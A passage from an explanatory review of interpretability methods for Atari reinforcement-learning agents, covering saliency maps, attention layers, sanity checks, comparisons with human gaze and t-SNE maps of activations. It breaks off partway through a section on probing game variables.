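In the example, *D* is about 0.006 and *K* about 0.99, so the score is 0.33. The table compares the two methods for three possible blurs of the same screen, where the original logits are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the first action has a probability of 79%:

| Logits after the blur | Probability of first action | Blur score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.9, −0.9) | 59% | 0.265 | 0.33 |
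| (1.0, −0.5, −2.0) | 79% | 1.5 | 0 |
| (2.0, 0.5, 1.5) | 55% | 3.125 | 0.34 |

SARFA correctly assigns no saliency to the second blur, which leaves the policy unchanged. The third blur changes only the logit of the third action, which is the kind of effect that *K* should discount. The discount is small (without it the score would be 0.39) because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two numbers, which here is Δ*p*.

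Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' choices better than maps made by blurring or by removing objects. For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, they give only example images, in which SARFA highlights smaller regions than the blur method does. These maps are easier to read, but we can't tell whether they are more accurate without an independent record of what the agents relied on.

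### What the blur maps suggested about strong and weak agents

Greydanus and colleagues trained A3C agents with a recurrent layer for 40 million frames each. The agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout all beat the human baseline. Greydanus writes in an informal account that the team guessed what each agent was doing before watching the saliency videos, and that all three guesses were wrong.

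The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. In ordinary video, it seemed to lure the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. But as the ball approached and the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, it highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves.

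The map fits that conclusion, but it would also fit an agent that follows the ball closely. This agent receives one frame at a time, so it has to track the ball's direction in its recurrent layer. The method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent still remembers where the ball was heading. If that memory is enough to predict the ball's position, blurring the ball will barely change the logits, even if the agent relies heavily on where the ball is. Greydanus calls memory a major limitation of the technique.

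In a first attempt to measure the role of memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the recurrent layer by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They note that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

In Space Invaders, the player's ship shoots at rows of aliens. It was unclear from video alone whether the agent was aiming at individual aliens or firing into dense groups. The actor's saliency map highlighted one alien, the agent then shot at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien before the reward arrived. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent was aiming. Both maps also tended to highlight the area above the ship, perhaps because it shows whether the ship has cover or a clear shot.

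In Breakout, they expected promising places for a tunnel to stand out from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map showed little activity at first. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames, which they describe as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". But the critic doesn't choose actions, so the highlight could mean that the network's estimate of future points depends on a gap in the wall, without the agent steering the ball there. The PPO agent that Tosch and colleagues tested didn't seem to aim for tunnels either.

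Greydanus and colleagues also made saliency maps of agents saved every 10 million frames of training. In Breakout, the untrained network's map was spread over the whole screen. Later, the actor's map centred on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner, where the tunnel forms. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents had maps centred on the shield in front of the ship and seemed to fire without aiming, and individual targets stood out in the maps only later.

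Researchers also used the maps to look for explanations of poor play. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents had maps that highlighted the corridors where Pac-Man had eaten the dots, but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. This led the researchers to notice that being caught brings no negative reward. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving platforms, the agent's map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen rather than the platform the player needed to land on. In Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains but not a nearby car. Each finding suggests a change to try when fixing the agent, but the maps alone can't show whether the missing highlight caused the bad play.

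### Agents that were given the answer

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose strategies they already knew. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, with one position for each action. For one group of agents, the lit pixel showed the move that a strong, trained agent would choose. For a control group, the hint pixels had random values. Both groups learned to imitate the strong agent's moves, so the first group could copy the move shown by the hint pixels, while the control group had to use the game itself.

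After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games. The first group's maps highlighted the hint pixels, though in some frames they also highlighted the ball. Students who watched the videos also judged the agents more accurately with the maps than without them.

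This is good evidence that blur maps can expose a shortcut that people can't see by watching the agent play. But it was an easy case, because the hints were always in the same place, away from the rest of the action, and specified the correct move exactly. A shortcut that uses an object in the game itself would be harder to spot. If an agent in Amidar used an enemy only to keep track of time, a map would highlight that enemy just as it would if the agent were avoiding it.

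### Attention layers built into the agent

Another approach is to restrict the information that reaches the agent's decision-making layers and record what gets through. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built such an agent and trained it on 57 games. Its convolutional layers turn the screen into a 27 by 20 grid of cells. Each cell has a key (a list of numbers used for finding things) and a value (a longer list describing what is there). Both lists also encode the cell's position.

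At each step, a recurrent layer produces four queries from its memory of the previous step. The agent compares each query *q* with the key *k* of every cell and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(*q* · *k*), with the sum over all 540 cells

It then multiplies each cell's values by the cell's weight and adds up the results. The four resulting lists are the recurrent layer's only input from the screen, and the four sets of weights serve as saliency maps. A query can match a kind of object anywhere, whatever is at a certain place, or a mixture of the two.

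Despite this restriction, the agent's median human-normalised score was 407%, compared with 285% for a conventional network without attention. The maps usually highlighted the player, enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the highlighted area moved along the corridors ahead of the player, which Mott and colleagues interpret as checking possible routes for enemies. In Space Invaders, two highlighted spots that they call "trip wires" followed the ship, one on each side, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them.

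To check the maps, they first set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and let the agent play four games. The scores stayed broadly similar, so the agent wasn't getting much information from the low-weight areas. They also pasted an extra fish into Seaquest images, at a time and place where none would normally appear. The map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. Since the fish existed only in the image, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is stronger evidence than a map alone because changing the input also changed how the agent played.

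Mott and colleagues also applied the blur method to the same agent in Ms. Pac-Man, and the results matched its attention maps well. The critic's blur map followed possible paths through the maze in this agent, but mostly highlighted the score in the conventional agent. So an agent with attention can be easier to interpret partly because it has learned to use different information, and its maps may reveal little about a conventional agent that plays the same game.

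When a cell is highlighted, the agent may be using information from pixels other than those directly beneath it. The layers that produce the grid include a recurrent one, in which each cell also receives information from its neighbours at the previous step. Over several steps, information about an object can spread to cells some distance away. The test with the small weights shows which cells the agent uses, but not where their contents came from.

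Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, tried a smaller change. They added an attention module after the convolutional layers of a DQN-style network and trained it with PPO on six games, with five training runs for each. One version kept the standard convolutional layers and scored about as well as the original network or better, but its maps were coarse because each cell covers a large part of the screen. A second version used smaller patches, which gave much crisper maps and usually lower scores:

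| Game | Original network | Coarse maps | Crisp maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The smaller patches may not be the main reason for the losses, because the second version also adds up its features over the whole screen to fit in memory, which discards their positions. When Nikulin and colleagues made the same change to the first version, its score in Beam Rider fell to 3,356. The crisp maps did show some plausible details. In Seaquest, they highlighted the oxygen gauge when it was nearly empty, and the submarine then surfaced for air.

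Pham and Cangelosi argue in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that ordinary convolutional layers also make attention maps inaccurate. The filters in these layers overlap, so one object can affect several neighbouring cells in the attention grid, and enlarging the grid to the size of the screen may put a highlight slightly to one side of the object. Their Interpretable Feature Extractor starts with filters that don't overlap, which divide the 84 by 84 image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each depending only on its own block of 6 by 6 pixels. An attention layer then assigns one weight to each cell, and overlapping filters are applied only after that.

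Pham and Cangelosi trained this agent on 57 games for 50 million frames each. It scored about as well as a version with overlapping filters throughout, and they report clear and accurate masks in every game. But they judged the masks by eye, and found them clear even where the agent scored badly. The method solves the problem of where to draw the highlight, but it doesn't explain what the later layers do with the highlighted information. The single mask also comes before the network separates value from advantage, so it can't show which of the two a highlighted object affects.

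### How attention changes during training

Most of these findings come from people describing what they see in a few maps. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) took measurements instead in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. All the agents had the same convolutional layers.

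Beylier and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units that contributed to it, one layer at a time. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and two inputs contributed to it in a ratio of 2 to 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. At the end, every pixel has a share of the output. The researchers add up the shares of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average over 50 labelled inputs. They use the same 50 inputs throughout training, so a change in the result must come from a change in the network.

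In Breakout, the share of saliency on the bricks and score display fell at first under all four algorithms, and the share on the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share climbed to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed around 20% in A2C and PPO. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached roughly 400 points.

Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks to test whether this mattered for play. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. The maps had therefore correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable, something that could not have been predicted from their scores on the normal game.

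Experience replay, which DQN and QR-DQN use and the other two don't, seems to be part of the cause. When Beylier and colleagues increased the number of stored moves from 100 to 1 million, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents that stored fewer moves also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and these results are averages over only three agents per setting.

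Beylier and colleagues also wrote a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward, and the second was a distraction. In the other, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. The first ball had the larger share of the saliency when the second was a distraction, but the second had the larger share when both affected the reward. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one with the larger share. Agents trained with the distracting ball still went for it some of the time, although hitting it had never earned them a reward.

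The percentages depend on the method. Beylier and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with gradients, averaged gradients and blurring, and DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks in every case. But in the custom Pong games, these three methods assigned over 60% of the total relevance to the background, much more than relevance propagation did. The percentages also depend on an object's size, since doubling the size of the ball raised its share even before training. A share of 60% for the bricks therefore means little alone, and the useful comparisons are between agents on the same images. The measure can also miss relationships between objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle, because it assigns relevance only to the objects.

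## Do claims drawn from saliency maps survive an experiment?

Researchers rarely tested the claims they drew from early saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Every claim described a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 had further experimental evidence. The untested claims include the "tunneling mode" in Breakout, the aiming in Space Invaders and the trip wires that Mott and colleagues described.

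The three tested claims held up. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorizing positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had learned, and the agent left the pellet uneaten. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, and it kept doing so after they inverted the triangle of enemy ships, although this no longer worked. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. These results are weak evidence about the other 43 claims, since researchers choose which claims to test and which tests to publish. The list of tests is also incomplete, because it omits the experiment in which Mott and colleagues pasted fish into Seaquest.

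Some claims would be hard to test as worded. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. An experiment could show that the agent shoots at divers, but it might fire at anything in line with the submarine, and it's unclear what result would show that it had misunderstood them. Atrey and colleagues suspect that people's expectations strongly influence how they interpret saliency maps. People understand games in terms of objects that cause things to happen, and they may assume that a highlighted patch of pixels corresponds to such an object inside the network.

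### Turning a map into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

*X* is salient ⟹ the agent has learned *R*, resulting in behaviour *B*

Here *X* is a set of concepts a person can see on the screen, *R* is a representation inside the network, and *B* is a pattern of actions over many frames. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to hit the ball toward the tunnel. A viewer can check *X* on the map and *B* in a recording, but has to infer *R*.

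To test *R*, one changes the game so that the concept is still there but other things are different. The weights of a trained network stay fixed, so if it recognizes tunnels in general, a tunnel somewhere else should be salient too. Whether a change is suitable depends on what it leaves alone, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention:

- A *distortion* changes pixels but neither the state of the game nor what a person would say the picture shows. An example is adding faint noise, invisible to a person, that alters the network's output.
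- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state of the game, and so the pixels, but keeps the concept in question. Mirroring the wall in Breakout moves a tunnel from one side to the other, but it is still a tunnel.
- A *fat-hand* intervention also changes concepts that the researcher wanted to keep. Teleporting the player to a new position, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy. The name comes from work on causal modelling.

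The same edit can belong to different classes for different claims. For example, sliding the wall sideways preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel above the paddle".

Greydanus and colleagues made their maps by blurring parts of the screen, which mostly distorts the picture. The result may be a picture the game could never draw, and training gave the network no reason to respond sensibly to such pictures. But a claim about tunnels concerns what the agent does in situations that can occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore made their changes in Toybox, the editable version of the games, so that the game drew the new screen.

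### Tunnels, scores and enemies

A claim drawn from a saliency map can fail an experiment because the map is inaccurate and highlights pixels that have little influence on the network's output. It can also fail when the map is accurate but the reader infers more than it supports. Better methods of making maps would fix only the first problem.

Atrey and colleagues watched saliency videos and chose three claims about behaviour that looked popular, unusual or interesting. They trained A2C agents with DQN's convolutional layers on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million steps, and made object, blur and gradient saliency maps of the same altered game situations.

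In Breakout, the saliency map of an ordinary screen strongly highlighted the gap in the wall. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the mirrored gap did not get a highlight of the same shape and strength. Mirroring the ball and paddle too, which preserved all the relative positions, didn't restore it. When they slid the wall sideways, the gap became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The highlight therefore depended heavily on where the gap was on the screen.

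The claim that the network has learned what a tunnel is seems to read too much into maps that show only that it responds to a particular gap. DQN's fully connected layer has separate weights for each part of the screen, so a network of this type can respond to a gap in one place and ignore the same gap elsewhere. An accurate map of such a network would look just like the maps that Atrey and colleagues obtained. Tosch and colleagues' PPO agent, which didn't seem to aim for tunnels, is further evidence against the claim. But the mirror test measured only the highlights, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't rule out an agent that always digs on one side and aims well at that one tunnel.

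The second claim came from Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers' hypothesis was that the agent had learned to use the score as a guide for crossing the board, and so followed similar paths in each game. This is plausible because Amidar is so predictable that a certain score could mark a certain moment. They altered the displayed digits in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 runs. For each change, they also calculated how closely the difference in reward from normal play tracked the difference in the salience of the score:

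| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the score's salience varied over time almost as it did in normal play. Even at the highest correlation, 0.274, one difference accounts for under 8% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four object-map correlations is statistically significant, but the values in their appendix show that three are. This discrepancy matters little, because with 1,000 time steps even a very weak correlation can be significant.

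The saliency map correctly indicated that the score affects the network's output, and altering the score did change how the agent played. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score. The agent might use the digits as a clock, as the hypothesis proposed, or it might have no use for them, and unfamiliar digits might just disturb its later layers. A network could be equally sensitive to the score area in both cases, so inferring a clock from the map is another case of over-reading.

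The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its salience. In the object maps, the relationship was not consistent across the five enemies. When the researchers then moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations between distance and salience were all between −0.063 and 0.039, indistinguishable from zero.

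In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were closer to the player, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one enemy still had a significant correlation, and it was weaker, at −0.126. So the enemies' closeness probably didn't cause the higher saliency seen in ordinary play. Enemies may tend to come close at moments when the network is sensitive to that part of the screen for some other reason.

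It is less clear which failure this case shows. For the object maps, the viewer's impression of the map was wrong. Here, Atrey and colleagues measured how moving an enemy changed the enemy's salience but not how it changed the agent's action, so it remains unknown whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. If it turns away from an enemy placed beside it, the maps are missing something important, which would be misreporting. Otherwise, the maps are right and the viewer's explanation is wrong.

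In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) object to the whole approach because, when a hypothesis fails, one can't be certain whether the map was faulty or the observer misread it. They also point out that people have to formulate and check each hypothesis by hand.

The experiments also cover only two games and one learning algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary because they were mainly proposing a method. They chose which claims to test, so the three failures don't show what share of the 46 claims would fail. The method works less well for agents with a recurrent layer, because they can remember earlier changes when a researcher makes several in a row. The paper's fairly modest conclusion is that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory, meaning that a map can suggest a hypothesis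 but researchers need something else to test it.

### Claims that survived

Beylier and colleagues designed their 2025 study with this criticism in mind, and its main claims, about the bricks in Breakout and the two balls in custom Pong, passed their tests. To check whether the balls' colours could explain the Pong finding, they trained more agents with the colours swapped and got the same result.

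These claims probably held up better partly because they were more modest. "This network depends on how the bricks look" is close to what a saliency map measures, and recolouring the bricks tests it directly, although a colour change is only a distortion under the classification above. "This agent aims at tunnels" involves a concept, a skill and a purpose, none of which a saliency map measures. Comparing several algorithms on the same images also helped.

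### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Other researchers have tried to test the maps without relying on a person's interpretation. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test for image classifiers that replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network learned, so the map should change a lot. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the map was made by multiplying the gradient by the input image, and the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout the test.

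A saliency map that only traced edges would be especially misleading on Atari. Many of the games have small, bright objects on a plain background, so the map would highlight the ball, the paddle and the score. Viewers expect an agent to use these, so the map would look convincing even for a network that had learned nothing.

Huber and colleagues ran this test on five methods that alter the image and measure the effect. In a first version of their benchmark, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) used DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 screens from each game. Two of the methods were the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA, which scores a region by its effect on the chosen action. The other three came from work on image classifiers:

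- Occlusion sensitivity slides a patch of one colour across the screen and records how much the chosen action's value falls.
- RISE hides many random combinations of areas at once, and averages the results to find which pixels tend to be visible when the output is high.
- LIME divides the screen into segments of similar pixels, hides random combinations of segments, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the segments left visible.

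Most of the saliency maps changed considerably when the network's weights changed. LIME's maps changed considerably by two of three similarity measures but not by the third, probably because that measure was picking up the borders of the segments, which stay the same whatever the network computes.

The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer. This is a serious weakness, because the output layer turns the network's features into values for particular actions. To find the cause, they tried two modifications. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring each region by its effect on the chosen action alone, instead of adding up its effects on all actions, made the maps depend much more on the weights. The problem was therefore the scoring formula rather than the blur. Puri and colleagues had criticized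 the formula for the same reason when they proposed SARFA.

This makes it riskier to read the older blur maps as explanations of particular moves. It is hard to say how much riskier, because Greydanus and colleagues applied the formula to the logits of A3C agents, whereas Huber and colleagues tested it on DQNs. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues also correctly showed which agents relied on hint pixels, so the method can find an important input in at least some cases.

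Passing the randomization test is necessary but far from sufficient. A program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would pass easily.

The test also raises a question about layer-wise relevance propagation, Beylier and colleagues' main method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied a version of it to an image classifier, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But Beylier and colleagues' conclusions about Breakout don't rest on this method alone, and a map that only traced outlines would have given the bricks the same share throughout training.

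In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) dispute part of the criticism based on image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that passes back only positive signals, behaves like an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues report that in agents for Breakout and Seaquest, its maps differed with how well the agent had learned. They also used it to find two bugs in an agent that seemed fine because it was scoring over 3,000 points. The map for the part of the network that estimates the value of a situation was strong and chaotic, which led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging two streams. This is a good example of exploratory use, since they used the map to decide where to look and the code to confirm the errors.

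### Do the highlighted pixels matter most?

A map could depend on the weights and still rank the pixels wrongly. A common check is to delete the most salient pixels first and see how fast the output falls. Huber and colleagues used insertion instead, because deletion is too similar to the way these maps are made. They start with a hidden screen and uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, in order of salience. After each step they run the network and record its output for the action it originally chose. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output rises early, which gives a large area under the curve.

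They measured both the Q-value, which mostly reflects the situation, and the advantage, which reflects the choice of action. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black or with random noise. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man, with randomly generated maps for comparison. The numbers are comparable only within a row, and LIME's are for one of the three ways of dividing up the screen that they tried:

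| Output and filling | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

No method did best in every test. With black filling, SARFA did best for the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Occlusion did best for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, while versions of LIME led in Breakout and had a small lead for the Q-value in Space Invaders. The difference between the two outputs makes sense, because the displayed score is a good indicator of how the game is going but of little use for choosing a move. The other methods regularly highlighted the score, whereas Huber and colleagues found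 no SARFA map that did. Someone who reads an occlusion map as the reason for a move may be looking at the reasons for a value estimate.

The results also depend on the filling, which is more worrying. With noise, random maps beat most methods in Ms. Pac-Man and, for the advantage, every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues could get the methods to do well with noise by changing how the maps were made. Occlusion with grey patches instead of black ones scored 2.98 with noise for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, but with black filling it scored about the same as a random map. They searched 4,918 combinations of settings and found none that worked in all conditions.

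So each map shows how sensitive the network is to one way of removing information, and which pixels count as most important depends on what replaces them. The insertion test has the same problem. The agent saw nothing like a screen that is 90% black or 90% noise in training, so the network's output on such a screen may reveal little about how the agent plays.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

Some researchers have compared saliency maps with where people look. They mostly use Atari-HEAD, which contains 44 hours of eye-tracking recordings of people playing 16 games. The games paused for the players instead of running at full speed, so their eye movements weren't rushed.

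Nikulin and colleagues used it to evaluate their attention layers, alongside two earlier attention designs, DAQN and RS-PPO, that they trained in the same way. One of their measures, shuffled AUC, tests whether a map is brighter where the player looked on that frame than where players looked on other frames. This way, a map gets no credit for always highlighting the middle of the screen. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

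| Game | Coarse maps | Crisp maps | DAQN | RS-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.530 | 0.698 | 0.758 | 0.654 |
| Enduro | 0.530 | 0.579 | 0.527 | 0.552 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.520 | 0.610 | 0.604 | 0.629 |
| Seaquest | 0.453 | 0.693 | 0.502 | 0.629 |
| Space Invaders | 0.656 | 0.419 | 0.679 | 0.678 |

Nikulin and colleagues found no clear winner. They write that all the models did better than random, but two of these scores are below chance. In Enduro, the crisp maps beat the coarse ones on this measure but did much worse on another, which averages the map's brightness at the points where the player looked. The network with crisp maps played Seaquest worse than the one with coarse maps, although its maps were much closer to human gaze.

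*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared blur maps of PPO agents with the predictions of a network trained on the human gaze data. Averaged over six games, their correlation was 0.170 before the agents were trained and 0.320 afterwards. During training, the maps' similarity to human gaze rose with the agents' scores (average correlation 0.813). Among agents trained with other algorithms, those with more human-like maps also tended to score higher.

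An accurate saliency map has to match what the network uses, so agreement with human gaze does not show that a map is accurate. If an agent plays by watching hint pixels that no person would look at, an accurate map of it will disagree with human gaze, while an inaccurate map that highlights every moving object may agree quite well. Some agreement also arises before an agent has learned anything, as in the 0.170 for untrained networks. And any two quantities that both increase during training will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

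Guo and colleagues also varied the agents' discount factor. In Breakout, the saliency maps of agents with a factor of 0.9 concentrated on the ball, while those of agents with a factor of 0.9999 concentrated on the number of lives left. People rarely look at that number because they can remember it, so the second group's maps match human gaze less well. Those maps may still be accurate, because the agents give more weight to distant rewards and have no memory beyond their last few frames.

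Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use, because they can attend to something at the edge of their vision, or remember where it was, without looking at it. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover this hidden part from people's actions. They trained one network to predict a player's next action and another to mask as much of the screen as possible while keeping the prediction accurate, which leaves the parts that help predict the action. The maps for human players covered less of the screen than those for trained agents and were closer to recorded gaze, though not identical to it. New agents guided by the maps learned significantly better than those guided by gaze. This suggests that the maps contain useful information that gaze lacks, but it doesn't confirm that people were using the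 parts of the screen that the maps kept.

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) calls eye tracking a "behavioural surrogate" for the machine's computation. It argues that nobody can confirm a heat map without independent knowledge of how the system works.

Human gaze can still help researchers choose what to test. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' saliency maps were less like human gaze on these frames than on ordinary ones, and in one example the map did not highlight an enemy that the gaze model did. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze on these frames, and in one example the agent ran into a ghost that its map had highlighted. The researchers interpret this to mean that the Montezuma's Revenge agents failed to pick out the danger, while the Ms. Pac-Man agents picked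 it out but chose a bad action. One could test this by moving or removing the enemy and seeing whether the agent's action changes. Guo and colleagues recommend following up their maps with experiments of this kind.

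## What can be read from an agent's internal activations?

A saliency map links pixels to outputs without showing the computation in between. In a DQN, the output layer's input is 512 numbers, the activations of the fully connected hidden layer. Any information about the screen that affects the choice of move must be encoded in those numbers. They are unlabeled, so researchers have had to find ways to work out what they represent.

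### Maps of the last layer

One option is to reduce the 512 numbers to two with t-SNE, which plots each game situation as a point on a flat map and places situations with similar activations close together where possible. Mnih and colleagues used it on a DQN in 2015. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, went further with DQNs for Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They mapped 120,000 recorded situations and coloured the points by facts such as the ball's position or the oxygen level.

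In Breakout, the points formed distinct groups, three of which contained situations where the agent was opening a tunnel on the left. Once play entered these groups, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished, and the value estimate rose along the way. One small group came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these situations high values, as it did when the tunnel was complete. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations reflect how the game works, not only how it looks.

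The Seaquest map helped explain the agent's weak play. Its groups differed mainly in oxygen level and in whether the submarine had picked up a diver. But the value estimates did not rise when there was a diver to rescue, and the agent never collected more than two of the six divers needed for the large bonus. In Pac-Man, the states in each group shared a pattern of remaining pellets and a player location. The agent also ate the four bonus pellets in a fixed order at nearly fixed times, so Zahavy and colleagues concluded that its policy was based on location.

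They then turned each map into a small model of the policy, called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process. A clustering algorithm sorts the situations into 15 to 25 groups, using the two map coordinates and the value estimate. It compares each situation along with those just before and after it, so a group tends to cover a continuous stretch of play. Each transition between groups counts as a skill, and they used the recordings to measure how often the agent uses it, how long it takes and how much reward it brings. The result is a diagram of about 20 circles joined by arrows.

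Values calculated from the diagram were close to the DQN's own estimates. Zahavy and colleagues also used the diagram to flag games that were going badly, by checking whether the agent's transitions between groups looked more like those in its low-scoring games than its high-scoring ones. Unflagged games scored 36% more than the average test game in Breakout, 20% more in Seaquest and 4.7% more in Pac-Man, so the diagram contains information about when play goes wrong. Nobody took over the flagged games, so we can't tell from these figures how much human intervention would raise scores.

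The maps don't establish Zahavy and colleagues' further conclusion that a DQN learns an internal model of its game without being trained to. The arrows come from recordings of play, and the game itself sends the ball above the wall after a tunnel opens. A network that only passed on what was on the screen could produce similar groups in the same order. Such and colleagues made t-SNE maps of Seaquest from the RAM state, without any network's activations, and even these separated agents with different strategies.

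### What makes a single unit respond?

Such and colleagues found the submarine unit in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent. They noticed it in videos that show every activation beside the game, then checked it against the image patches that activated it most. They found no similarly specialised unit in the two kinds of evolved agent, whose activations seemed more spread out. Some first-layer filters responded to the edges of the screen, which may give later layers a fixed reference point, and others responded to blinking objects.

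They also generated images by repeatedly adjusting pixels to increase the activation of one chosen unit. The finished image should show what the unit responds to. For Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN, an image made for one output unit in Seaquest seemed to show submarine positions and the seabed. For the plain DQN, the images for output units showed nothing recognisable. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one of three Rainbow units seemed to respond to the lanes.

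With patches from recorded play, we can't tell whether a unit responds to a submarine or to whatever usually appears with one, and an artificial image may not resemble anything the game would draw. The examples are also few and come from selected networks, so we can't use them to estimate what share of units a person could interpret.

### Reading game variables with a probe

Probing replaces the observer's impression with a score. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated listings of the games' code to find out which byte of memory stores what. Their resource, AtariARI, labels 308 variables in 22 games, including six in Pong and 35 in Breakout, most of which record whether a brick is still there. A probing experiment then has four steps:

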